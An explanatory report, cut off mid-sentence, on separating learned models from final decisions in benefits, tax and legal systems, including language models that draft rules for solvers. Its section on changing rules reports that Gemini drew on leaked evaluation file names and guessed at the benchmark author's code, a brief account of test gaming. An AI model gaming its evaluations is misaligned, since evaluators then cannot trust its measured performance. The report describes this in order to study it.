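# Separating learned models from final decisions in automated decision systems

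## What it means to separate a model from a decision

Government agencies, courts, banks and insurers make very large numbers of decisions about people. Many of them now use machine learning for part of this work but not for the last step. A *learned model* is a program whose makers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it out rule by rule. It may be a risk score with a handful of inputs or a language model that extracts facts from letters. In these systems, a person or a conventional program carries out the *decision stage*, the step that determines the outcome for the person concerned. Anything a model does before or around that step is an *auxiliary task*. European law has its own list of such tasks.

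An organisation with this arrangement can truthfully say that no model decided the case. The model may still have influenced the result, and how much depends on where in the process it was used.

### One application, from form to outcome

Suppose a woman who has lost half her working hours applies for help with her rent. She fills in an online form and uploads a lease, three payslips and a letter from her landlord. A language model could read these files and enter the rent and wages in the agency's database. Another model could send the application to the queue for simple cases or to officials who know about irregular work. A third could estimate the chance that something in it is wrong, so that an investigator can check it before the agency pays.

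Someone or something must then decide whether she qualifies, and for how much. A model could contribute here too without deciding, by recommending that the agency grant the claim. After the decision, one model could draft the letter telling her the outcome, and another could check the decision against the file and flag any mismatch before the letter goes out. Months later, a model could analyze a year of successful appeals and propose a change to the rules, perhaps a different way of averaging uneven wages.

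Any of these seven tasks can change what she receives, though none of them is the decision stage.

### A program decides, or a person does

The agency can use a *rule engine* for the decision stage. This is a program that applies written rules to stated facts and always gives the same answer for the same input. For the rent claim, the rules might set an income limit for each household size and a ceiling on the rent that counts. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways of coupling language models with such engines. In all of them, the model's answer enters the engine only as a dated record, and the rules determine whether it is accepted. A rule might accept "rent: 940" only if the model also supplied a quotation that appears word for word in the lease.

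A rule engine applies rules that people wrote down, so a program is not a rule engine just because it gives consistent answers. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a system in which a frozen learned model chooses a support measure for a student, such as a call from a tutor, a reminder, or no action. The model always returns the same action for the same inputs, but nobody wrote a rule for that choice. A language model with rules in its prompt is not a rule engine either; *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that such models make systematic errors when they work through exceptions to exceptions.

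Alternatively, a person such as an official, a judge or a loan officer can make the decision after seeing the model's output, and may depart from it, which is called an *override*. A person is useful in cases that the designers of the system's input form did not foresee. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness and machine learning, describes an assessment for state-funded home care in which one field was for foot problems. The assessor entered that there were none, because the applicant was an amputee. The entry was literally correct, but the software had no field for recording the amputation.

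So the two arrangements fail in different ways. A score cannot affect a rule engine that does not take it as an input, but the engine will compute from a false fact without flagging an error. A caseworker may catch the false fact but may also rely on the score.

### Why organisations separate them, and what they give up

The reasons for separating a model from a decision are partly legal. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, states that a system needs express authority in legislation to make a decision itself under an Act. An agency without that authority therefore has a reason to leave the final step to an official. Discretionary decisions raise a further difficulty. Deciding whether someone is a "fit and proper person" under an Act, for example, requires a judgement on the merits of the case, and a program with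 preset criteria may restrict the decision-maker's discretion, which lawyers call fettering. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, advises them not to automate discretions before taking independent legal advice, because the courts have not yet clearly resolved the issue.

Written rules also make it easier to state reasons and hear an appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests tagging every rule in a system with the section of the Act it comes from. If the rent claim fails, the agency can then name the provision and the figure, and a tribunal can check both, whereas a risk score of 0.71 would give it very little to check.

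Consistency is a more limited benefit than it seems. A rule engine treats identical claims identically, no matter who is on duty, but it applies a foolish rule just as evenly. The same textbook chapter gives the example of a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes, which is consistent but still arbitrary.

The organisation mainly gives up predictive accuracy. A committee that settles rules by discussion relies on its sense of what matters, whereas a model trained to predict an outcome weights facts only by how much they help the prediction, and can consider far more of them at once. Training a model also requires people to name the outcome they want to predict, which committees can avoid doing. The loss of accuracy depends on the task. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of kidneys from deceased donors, a set of readable rules performed competitively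 with a black-box model, and clinicians could review 113 rules instead of 21,574 individual organs. However, the study measured both systems against past decisions, some of which may have been wrong.

Separating the model from the decision also takes time and money. A claim that needs an official has to wait for one. A rule engine is quick once it has the facts, but extracting them costs money. Handschuh and colleagues spent 43.6 cents extracting facts from 376 contract documents, while a model working alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the extraction pays for itself only after about 36 questions. On single decisions, the model alone was also correct. The engine was worth the expense on questions that asked for a complete list, where the model alone, at a low-effort setting, got none of six exactly right.

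### Criteria that nobody can read

Learned models can be accurate but hard to explain, and Katherine Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) examines how this difficulty affects the institutions that use them. In large decision systems, agenda setters, such as a legislature, choose the goals, rulemakers turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to cases. These people have to explain things to one another, but most of the debate about explaining algorithms focuses on the person who receives the decision.

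The people responsible for a learned tool can state which criteria they automated, what outcome the model predicts and what that outcome stands in for, which facts it takes as inputs, where the training data came from, and how they tested the model. They can also specify how an adjudicator should combine the output with other information. But for many models, they cannot explain how the inputs lead to the score.

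That gap is a particular problem for making criteria, because rulemakers ordinarily guard against bad rules by reading them and imagining unusual cases. Strandburg gives the example of a model that researchers trained to triage pneumonia patients, which did very well in tests. The researchers had also built a less accurate but readable model from the same data. When they read it, they found that it treated asthma as a sign of low risk, although pneumonia patients with asthma are at high risk. Hospitals had routinely put these patients in intensive care, where they did well, and the data recorded the good outcomes. The team could have foreseen this problem but noticed it only when they read the rule. The more accurate model presumably had the same fault, and perhaps others that nobody could look for because the model was not readable.

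A court can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit without knowing why the limit was set at that level, but a judge deciding whether to depart from a sentencing guideline needs to know what the guideline already takes into account. A score whose basis people cannot understand therefore works better as a binding threshold than as advice. This is a problem when a person makes the final decision, because the score then serves as advice.

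Some people object that human minds are black boxes too. Strandburg replies that institutions require people to give reasons precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to bias, and that nobody expects those reasons to be an exact record of their thinking. In her view, agencies need not ban such tools, but they should treat them as rules, publish the parts that can be explained, and keep a record of the data and the tests. Her argument applies much more strongly to some auxiliary tasks than to others. If a model extracts a rent figure, an official can check it against the lease, but there is no such document for checking a score.

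### Four routes by which influence returns

Separation takes the model out of the decision step, but one way the model can still affect the result is through the facts it supplies. If a model takes the rent from a lease that expired last year, the quotation check passes because the sentence does occur in the document, and the engine then calculates the wrong benefit. Handschuh and colleagues concede that their own design lets through a plausible wrong value if it passes every measurable check, and that catching it takes a second reader or a cross-check.

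A model that misreads a lease harms one claimant, but an error in a rule it drafts affects everyone in the situation concerned for as long as the rule is in force. The rule can be well formed and pass every test case, yet still be wrong in a situation that no test case covers. Human programmers have the same power when they turn a vague policy into code and resolve the ambiguity themselves.

A model can also shape outcomes by determining which cases people examine. Suppose a model scores rent claims and investigators open the top 5 per cent. Even if each investigator judges independently, they will find errors only among the claims the model selected, and mistakes in the other 95 per cent will go undetected. The findings can then look like proof that the model works, much as police who patrol where a model predicts crime will observe more crime there. Selecting cases may not always be an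 auxiliary task, either. OPC lists the choice to begin an investigation among the decisions that call for judgement, so a score that triggers one automatically may itself amount to a decision.

A model's output can also influence the judgement of the person who sees it. An official who reads "likely ineligible" before opening the file may look for grounds to refuse. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proposes that a judge's response to a tool depends on how often she sees its recommendations, how heavy her workload is and how much she trusts it.

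A rule engine at the decision stage closes only this last route. A person making the decision doesn't close any of them, but may correct a wrong fact if they have enough time and access to the lease.

### Why agreement is not influence

*Model influence* is the difference between the decisions people make with a model's output and those they would have made without it. The *agreement rate*, which an agency might use to check whether its officials think for themselves, does not measure this influence. It is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the model's output.

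Suppose officials in two offices each match the model in 95 per cent of cases. Without seeing it, officials in the first office would have matched it in 94 per cent of cases, and officials in the second in 70 per cent. The model raised agreement by 1 percentage point in the first office and by 25 in the second, even though the agreement rate is the same in both.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, provide terms that make the distinction between a model and a decision exact. For yes-or-no decisions, they sort each case by whether the official's decision would match the algorithm's recommendation if the official saw the recommendation, and whether it would match if the official did not.

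| Class | Match if hidden | Match if shown |
|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | yes | yes |
| Never aligned | no | no |
| Yielding | no | yes |
| Contrarian | yes | no |

Agreement with the output shown is the always-aligned share plus the yielding share. With the output hidden, it is the always-aligned share plus the contrarian share. Subtract one from the other and the always-aligned cases drop out:

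shift in agreement = yielding − contrarian

The shift is therefore the minimum share of decisions that the model changed. In the first office, 5 per cent of decisions differ from the model when officials see it, so up to 5 per cent could be contrarian. Yielding decisions would then make up 6 per cent, and the model would have changed 11 per cent of decisions even though the shift was only 1 point. The same arithmetic gives a range of 25 to 35 per cent for the second office. Wang and Baiocchi assume that there are no contrarian decisions when they estimate effects on yielding cases, and the shift equals the share of decisions that the model changed only if that assumption holds.

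To measure how officials decide when the model's recommendation is hidden, an agency has to run the model silently on some cases and record what it would have recommended without showing anyone. Even then, "without the model" is ambiguous, because an official who loses a tool after using it for a year may decide differently from one who never had it. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated use.

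Another test changes the model's output rather than hiding it as the silent run does. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) defines *algorithmic sensitivity* as how much decisions change when a less favourable prediction for the same person is replaced with a more favourable one. This test is useful when several equally plausible models would give one applicant different scores. Like the silent run, it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

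A score can also influence decisions when people do not follow it at all. In the child-protection field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025), outcomes improved when workers had access to a risk score, even though they did not direct their investigations towards children with higher scores. They used other information to target better on other dimensions, and an agreement rate would not have captured any of the benefit.

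### Who answers for the result

Knowing how much a model affects a decision does not settle who is accountable for it. Software tends to obscure accountability because the decision can seem to come from nobody. Accountability becomes definite when it is known who must give reasons for the decision, who can correct the outcome, and who bears the consequences of an error.

Australian drafting practice, according to OPC, requires a law that lets a system make decisions to name a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or the head of an agency. The system's decision then typically counts as that person's own. This gives the claimant someone to ask for reasons, though a department head responsible for a million automated decisions may not have read any of them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore asks for a statement in plain English that sets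 out the findings of fact and the weighing of evidence, and does not accept a printout of the result as a substitute. People also need to know which decisions are automated so that they can ask about them. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), recommends that agencies publish which decisions they automate and what type of tool they use, including simple calculators. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will also require privacy policies to describe the kinds of substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people.

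Who can correct a wrong decision depends on what caused the error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman holds that people must be able to dispute a decision made "by or with the assistance of" an automated system, so this applies even when the system only assisted. A caseworker can correct a wrong rent figure by checking the lease, but cannot change a bad rule. The people who maintain the rules have to do that and then reopen the earlier cases. A score that singled the claimant out for investigation is the hardest to contest, because the letter refusing her claim may not mention it.

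An error first harms the claimant, who still has to pay the rent while waiting for a correction. *AUSTRALIA*, a notice from the International Ombudsman Institute, concerns an investigation that the Commonwealth Ombudsman published in August 2025 into automatic cancellations of income support. The system had cancelled payments without taking job seekers' circumstances into account. A fixed program with no learned model can fail in the same way if it isn't updated when the law changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to plan, before a system starts, how they would find and repair errors on a large scale, whether by suspending decisions, remaking them one at a time or granting waivers to everyone affected. Without such a plan, each claimant has to appeal individually to recover the money.

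## Language models that draft rules for a fixed program

Lawyers and programmers have written the rules for rule engines by hand for decades. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues published the British Nationality Act 1981 as a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and if-then rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Governments in New Zealand, France and Germany have since backed similar projects, usually under the name *rules as code*. The work is slow because every "unless" and "or" in a statute has to become an exact condition.

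A language model can write the first draft of the rules. People then test and correct the draft, and the engine applies the version they approve. The drafting ends before any claimant applies, and no model runs when the engine decides a case. The language model can therefore influence the outcome only through how it translated the law into rules.

### From statute to running program

The Eligibility Module, a product of the software company Aethis, works this way. People at the company wrote *Confidently Wrong*, the July 2026 paper that describes the module.

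In the authoring phase, a language model receives the statute, official guidance and application forms, divided into labelled passages. It drafts rules in a small formal language and tags each rule with the label of the passage that supports it. A checking program looks up the label and stores the quotation. If the model gave no label, or a wrong one, the program picks the passage closest in meaning to the rule, which is occasionally a neighbouring clause that does not support it.

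Specialists in the field also write test cases, each describing an imaginary applicant and the outcome they should get under the law. These include ordinary cases, borderline cases, and cases written only to test the exceptions. The software runs the draft on all of them and sends the failures back to the model, which tries again. A draft that passes becomes a fixed, numbered version. Experts may also read the rules, but Aethis relies mainly on the tests. No independent reviewer has compared the generated rules with authoritative readings of the law.

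In the execution phase, the system uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. The solver combines the approved rules with one applicant's facts and returns a result in under a millisecond, along with the conditions that produced it and the passages that support them. In Aethis's UK immigration pilot, a solicitor sees this result and makes the decision, so even the solver only assists.

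The developers guarantee this execution, but not the retrieval of the legal texts or the drafting of the rules.

### The Aethis benchmark

To show why executing the rules matters, the developers compared the module with eight language models that read the legal text and decided each case themselves. The benchmark has 225 scenarios in four parts. Two parts cover UK naturalisation requirements, and the strongest models made no errors on them. The other two are harder and use an invented statute on spacecraft crews and an invented construction insurance policy, both with exceptions to exceptions.

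Under the spacecraft statute, a pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence (A). Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt in any event (D). An applicant therefore meets the requirement if

A or D or (B and not C)

is true. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, apparently because they treated the exemption for veterans as if it depended on age.

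| Wrong answers | Spacecraft, March 2026 | Spacecraft, April 2026 | Insurance, March 2026 | Insurance, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility Module | 0 of 68 | 0 of 68 | 0 of 58 | 0 of 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 68 | – | 2 of 58 (3%) | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 68 (10%) | 1 of 68 (1%) | – | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0 of 68 | – | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 68 (9%) | 8 of 68 (12%) | – | 2 of 74 (3%) |
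| GPT-5-mini | 17 of 68 (25%) | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | – | 12 of 58 (21%) | 9 of 74 (12%) |

The two remaining models were tested only on shorter versions. GPT-5-nano got 26 of 48 spacecraft cases wrong, and GPT-5.3 got 4 of 11 insurance cases wrong. When the developers told Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, its wrongful rejections on the spacecraft cases fell from 7 to 4, but it also approved 20 applicants who should have failed.

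By April the best models had caught up with the module on these tests, so accuracy alone is now a weak argument for the fixed engine, and stability is a better one. An approved rule set gives the same answer until somebody replaces it, whereas the answers from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 changed between March and April even though the model names and the prompt stayed the same.

The module's zeros were also nearly guaranteed, because it ran the same formal rules that the developers had written by hand as the reference answers. The benchmark shows that a solver executes rules faithfully, but it does not test whether a model can draft them.

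A second experiment comes closer to testing that. The developers had their pipeline draft rules for nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions, while Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts of each case. The combination answered 900 of 949 cases correctly, more than any of three models working alone. It did best on questions with several conditions, such as whether a statement is hearsay, where it got 45 of 47 right and the models alone got 35 to 40. But the developers chose the nine tasks because they suited the engine. On six tasks drawn at random, the combination's lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance.

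### Errors made in drafting

Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) examined such drafts in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*. They gave seven models a simplified hospital insurance policy and nine questions about whether it covered a claim. When asked directly, five of the models got seven questions right in all ten trials. The researchers then had the models translate the policy and the claims into Prolog and worked out the answers from the code. Six of the seven models did worse, and Llama 3.1 fell from 78 to 41 per cent correct. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the exclusions with "and" where the policy required "or", so a claimant would lose cover only if, say, they were both injured while firefighting and at least 80 years old.

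The drafts improved greatly when experts told the models which facts a claim would contain. Three of four models then encoded the simple policy perfectly in all five attempts. Two fertility coverages from a Stanford student health plan were harder, even with this help and documentation of the existing code. OpenAI's o1 scored 95 and 87 per cent on the test claims, and GPT-4o scored 56 and 37 per cent. These are old models, and newer ones would presumably do better, but the types of error are instructive. GPT-4o left out a condition that women aged 39 and over must have had a hormone test in the past six months. Another model, o3-mini, applied an exception for women with premature ovarian failure to every woman over 40. DeepSeek-R1 left out a closing parenthesis. This last error is the least worrying because the program will not run until someone fixes it, whereas a program missing the hormone-test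 condition still runs.

*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) compares rules drafted by a language model with rules in public use. The Dutch government runs a website where people check whether an activity such as putting up a wind turbine needs a permit, and it publishes the hand-written decision models behind the site. Graus had GPT-5.1 draft 95 of these decision models again from the statute, and 58 could be tested. When GPT-5.1 was given the exact list of inputs and outputs, its drafts gave the official answer for an average of 51 to 53 per cent of input combinations, depending on the example in the prompt. For a third of the models, the best of five drafts gave the official answer for every combination. Since Graus gave rare combinations the same weight as common ones, the figure for real applicants could be quite different.

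A reviewer could not have identified the bad drafts from their structure. One draft, on wind turbine noise, closely resembled the official structure but produced the same results on only 30 per cent of inputs. Another, on alarm installations, reduced nine decision steps to two and produced the same results on every input.

### One clause, two programs

These experiments had an accepted answer to compare with. An agency that encodes a new statute may not have one, and sometimes the text supports two answers. Suppose the rent scheme contains this clause:

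*A person with savings above 10,000 does not qualify, unless she is a carer or a student under 25.*

"Under 25" may limit only the word next to it, or it may limit the whole phrase. Lawyers have a canon of interpretation for each. The two readings give two programs:

```
Reading 1:  exempt = carer OR (student AND age < 25)
Reading 2:  exempt = (carer OR student) AND age < 25
```

The woman whose working hours were cut is 41, looks after her father and has savings of 12,000. She qualifies under reading 1 but not under reading 2.

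| Claimant with savings above 10,000 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carer, 22 | qualifies | qualifies |
| Student, 22 | qualifies | qualifies |
| Student, 30 | refused | refused |
| Neither, 41 | refused | refused |
| Carer, 41 | qualifies | refused |

A tester who tried only the first four claimants would approve either program. The clause depends on four yes-or-no facts (savings, caring, studying and age), which can combine in sixteen ways. The readings differ in only two of these, both involving a carer aged 25 or over with too much in savings.

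Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models encode ten provisions of EU law and used a solver to find every set of facts on which two encodings gave different results. Roughly half of the pairs with enough in common to compare disagreed on at least one set of facts. Pairs with more shared structure did not disagree on noticeably fewer cases. A model then turned selected disagreements into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

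In one story, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. The EU's AI Act prohibits the system under four of the encodings but not under four others. The results differ because some encodings of an exception require data used in law enforcement to have also been lawfully acquired, and others do not. The European Commission and civil-society groups disagree about the same wording. Another story exposed a clear mistake in one model's encoding, which required two conditions where either was enough. The method cannot find a misreading that every model shares, and two of the encodings in this second example did share a further error.

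### Korean firms and a transitional rule

If the person who grades a drafted rule has read the same statute, a high score may only mean that the model and the grader interpreted it the same way. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, looked for answers that did not depend on the grader. Listed companies in Korea state in each annual report whether they are a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 firms for the years 2015 to 2023. The statements are the firms' own assessments, not official rulings, so some are probably wrong, but the firms made them without knowing how Bae interpreted the statute.

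Bae first wrote a rule by hand, and it agreed with 89.1 per cent of the statements. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from facts the rule did not have, such as who owned the firm. The difficult part of the law was a transitional provision that appears in an addendum to the statute but not in its main text. When Korea replaced its size tests in 2015, this provision let firms that had qualified under the old tests keep their status until 31 March 2018. Including the addendum and a related limit on grace periods raised the rule's agreement with the statements for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent.

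Four models then drafted rules from different selections of the law. For firms covered by the addendum, Claude Opus 5.5's programs for 2015 matched 93.5 per cent of the statements when its materials included the addendum and 34.8 per cent when it had only a short list of main provisions. Gemini 3.8 Flash often reached the right result without the addendum. The input form had a field for a firm's status before 2015, and many of Gemini's programs used it to grant such firms an ordinary three-year grace period. This gave correct outcomes up to 2017, but on the wrong legal ground, and after that the grace period and the addendum led to different results. When Bae removed the field, Gemini's agreement with the hand-written rule on these firms fell from 85 to 48 per cent. In the comparison Bae had planned in advance, which covered all four models, no way of selecting the law was reliably better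 than the main alternative.

The addendum is also ambiguous about the ordinary grace period. One sentence bars the protected firms from it, but doesn't make clear whether the bar ends in 2018 along with the protection or continues afterwards. Bae found no court or ministry that had answered the question. The two readings produce different results for 189 of the statements, of which 130 fit a permanent bar and 59 fit a temporary one. Before Bae corrected errors in how software had extracted the statements, the split was 113 to 104. A practising lawyer also favoured the permanent bar, but neither the counts nor the lawyer's opinion settles the legal question.

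Bae's figures also show how grading a program against one's own reading of the provisions can overstate its accuracy. With a fuller set of provisions, Gemini's programs gained 2.1 percentage points of agreement with Bae's rule, but only 0.6 points of agreement with the firms' statements. Some difference was inevitable because the rule is not always right. If it is right with probability 0.891, each extra case in which a program copies it is a gain with that probability and a loss otherwise, so the expected net gain is 0.891 − 0.109, or about 0.78 of a case. The gain against the firms' statements should therefore have been about 1.6 points. The smaller gain suggests that the programs were partly copying Bae's reading where it was wrong. Bae treats this result as exploratory, but it is still a reason for caution about any benchmark whose developers wrote the answers, including the one from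 Aethis.

### Approving a rule and approving a case

An official who approves a rule, rather than a single case, is deciding for people who have not applied yet. Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 people who claim rent support each year are carers over 25 with savings above the limit. If the agency approves reading 2 by mistake, the engine refuses all 500. If officials interpreted the clause themselves, perhaps a fifth would choose reading 2, and about 100 carers would be refused. The officials' decisions would also conflict, which might lead someone to notice the ambiguity, whereas the engine's decisions would all be consistent.

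One argument for having language models draft rules is that people can inspect, test and repeal a written rule. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), which describes a system for turning statutes into Python code, argues that compliance officers can read the code, run tests on it and revise it. Reviewing the rules instead of each claim also saves time. At five minutes each, checking 100,000 claims takes more than 8,000 hours. An agency could spend a tenth of that time on the rules and examine every clause more carefully than a caseworker could examine each claim.

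The agency can also run both readings of the rule over last year's claims and count the outcomes that change. If lawyers have written their own version, the agency can use that count to measure the model's influence directly, without hiding a recommendation from officials. The influence of a risk score is harder to measure. Comparing a model's draft with a perfect human one is also unfair, because human drafts vary too. Bae cites a study in which legally trained people encoded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on the key terms.

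This shows that people can find a bad reading, but it is less certain that they will find it before the rule takes effect. Expert review catches some bad readings. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a qualitative evaluation of code that a model had drafted from an article of EU data protection law found additions and simplifications that changed the scope of key terms. Automatic checks help with contradictions but much less with gaps. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used a solver to flag extracted rules that both require and forbid the same thing. On part of the AI Act, their pipeline produced rules for an average of 11 of the 20 passages in which human annotators had found them. A solver cannot detect the missing rules this way, because it can only compare rules that have been extracted.

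So the reply holds only if the agency actually inspects the rules. A sensible minimum would be to have several models, or a model and a lawyer, encode the same clause separately, and to have a qualified person choose between the versions in every case where they differ. Publishing the approved rules, as the Dutch government does, lets claimants' advisers check them too. Repealing a rule does not help the 500 carers already refused unless the agency also reopens their claims.

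### Changing the rules later

A model can also propose changes after the system has started. Parliament may amend the statute, or a newer model may draft the same clause differently. At Aethis, neither changes the version in use. Redrafting produces a new version, the software reruns all the tests, and the old version stays on record. The developers admit they have not resolved the risk that a model whose behaviour has shifted could draft a wrong rule that happens to pass the tests.

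Who must approve a change drafted by the model should depend on what the change does. A programmer can approve a correction to a misspelled field name. Suppose instead that, after older carers win their appeals, the model drafts a switch from reading 2 to reading 1. The edit affects only one pair of brackets, but it changes the agency's interpretation of the law for everyone. In Strandburg's terms this is a rulemaker's work, so approval should come from the official who answers for the scheme, after taking legal advice. Nobody in the agency can approve raising the savings limit to 15,000, because the limit is in the statute.

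Approval also has to cover the tests, because automatic repair makes programs follow whatever interpretation the tests assume. Bae tried a process that sent programs back to the models for correction when they violated certain requirements. One of the requirements, all of which Bae had written, assumed that the bar on grace periods was permanent, and the repaired programs followed that reading. In the first program Bae examined, the firms' statements supported the repaired version in 215 of the changed cases and the original in 170. With the uncorrected data, they had supported the repaired version in 192 and the original in 212.

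A model that drafts rules should therefore not be able to edit the tests, and it should probably not see all of them. Bae had to discard a first round of runs because the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In a side test from that round, Gemini gave the correct revenue ceiling every time without being given the law. Once it was isolated from the files, it was correct 60 per cent of the time. In a later run on German hospital rules, Gemini's notes included guesses about the benchmark author's code.

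Finally, the approver has to decide when the new version starts and which claims it covers. A carer who applied in March and is still waiting when the rule changes in June could fall under either version. The Korean addendum was written to settle this kind of question, and the drafted programs got that provision wrong most often when their materials left it out.

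## Language models that read records for a fixed program

A model that reads documents supplies the facts that the engine applies the rules to, so it must run on every claim, unlike a model that drafts the rules. It will keep misreading some documents for as long as the system runs, and testing the rules will not find these errors.

### From a payslip to a calculation

The designers first decide which facts the engine needs and define a field for each, such as monthly wages as an amount, the start of the lease as a date, and household size as a whole number. The model can fill in only these fields, so its output cannot include an impression that the applicant is unreliable. Any relevant fact without a field is also lost.

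Extraction comes next. Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, describe a system for the German central bank, which has to check whether securities qualify as collateral for its loans. It deals with bonds and not people, but the design would suit a benefits agency. For each fact, the model returns the value as printed, a standardised version of it and an exact quotation. A record for the rent claim might look like this:

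```
field:       monthly wages
as printed:  1,940.00
value:       1940
quotation:   "Total 1,940.00"
source:      March payslip, page 1
```

Standardising a value can introduce an error. In one of the central bank examples, "10.000,00€", which is ten thousand euros in German notation, becomes "EUR 10.000". A program that parses numbers in English notation would read that as ten euros.

The quotation links the fact to its source, but models often alter text slightly when they copy it. Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, used Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract the description of the offence from Slovak criminal verdicts. Of 100 sampled extracts, only 26 matched the court's text exactly, although another 71 were at least 95 per cent similar. The researchers therefore had a program find the corresponding passage in the verdict and store that instead. This guarantees that the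 words are the court's, but the model may still have picked the wrong passage. Its extracts closely matched the passages marked by law students in 91.75 per cent of 400 verdicts and in 84 per cent of 200 harder ones.

A validation program then checks that each value has the right type, falls within a plausible range and agrees with the other documents. The applicant or an official then confirms the facts. Document AI, a tool from the US company Nava PBC, supports this step for food benefits. It started in Pennsylvania, and Nava PBC is now piloting it in Maryland. According to Civic Tech Chat's podcast episode *Six Weeks to Launch* (October 2026), the tool checks that an uploaded document is legible and of the right type, then extracts key fields for review. It contains no eligibility policy, and applicants can go ahead with a document it has flagged. Its developers warn that "confidence does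 not mean accuracy", since a model can give a wrong figure a high confidence score. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes a form-filling assistant that marks every field the model filled in and explains where the data came from.

The applicant knows her wages better than any official does, but she can correct an entry only if she understands it. She will understand "monthly wages: 1,940" but may not understand "countable income: 1,940."

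Finally, the engine calculates the result. It should treat an empty field as unknown and request the fact, since a missing wage does not mean a wage of zero.

### Tax cases with and without a solver

The best evidence for this arrangement comes from tax. SARA, a public set of test cases, contains nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 invented cases. Its creators translated both the sections and the cases into Prolog by hand. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used the 100 cases in which the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right to the nearest dollar.

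In one condition, the model read the statutes and the case and worked out the tax itself. In another, it received five similar cases with their Prolog translations and translated only the facts of the new case. A solver then applied a hand-written Prolog version of the statutes to those facts. If the program failed to run within ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

The researchers also assigned a dollar cost to each kind of mistake. Overstating someone's tax costs the full amount overstated. Understating it costs 20 per cent of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and a tenth of the tax due. A refusal costs $270, the average American's cost of filing a return.

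| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 with solver | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| GPT-4.1 with solver | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1 with solver, two matching answers required | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |

The number of errors is a poor guide to their cost. With the solver, GPT-5's five refusals account for $13.50 of the $15.78, so its nine wrong answers cost only $228 in total. GPT-4.1's eight errors cost more than $23,000. Running GPT-4.1 twice and refusing whenever the two results differed eliminated the expensive errors but added nine refusals.

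These cost estimates are rough because a few large errors dominate them. The 90 per cent interval around GPT-5's $299.11 extends about $288 either way. The estimates also leave out the work of encoding the statutes. Without the hand-written statutes and examples, GPT-5 had to write the relevant rules as well as the facts. It got 53 cases right and 13 wrong, and refused 34.

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with twelve models. GPT-4o got the right tax in 10 per cent of cases on its own and in 82 per cent when it only translated the facts for the solver. GPT-5.1 improved by one percentage point, from 82 to 83. So the solver adds much less accuracy when the model is already good at the calculation, just as the best models caught up with the Aethis engine.

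The solver's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar material. Several models could pick out SARA's original wording from close paraphrases, which suggests they had seen the cases in training. The researchers therefore changed numbers in the statutes and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that involve a calculation, GPT-5 alone fell from 98 to 73 per cent, while GPT-5 with the solver stayed at 95. A benefits agency similarly has to apply new numbers whenever the legislature changes a threshold.

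### Ten facts at 98 per cent

Suppose the rent scheme needs ten facts about each claimant, and the model reads each one correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of files with no error at all is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817

and about 18.3 per cent of files contain at least one wrong fact. Many of these errors will make no difference to the outcome. If a quarter of the faulty files do change outcome, the share of wrong decisions is

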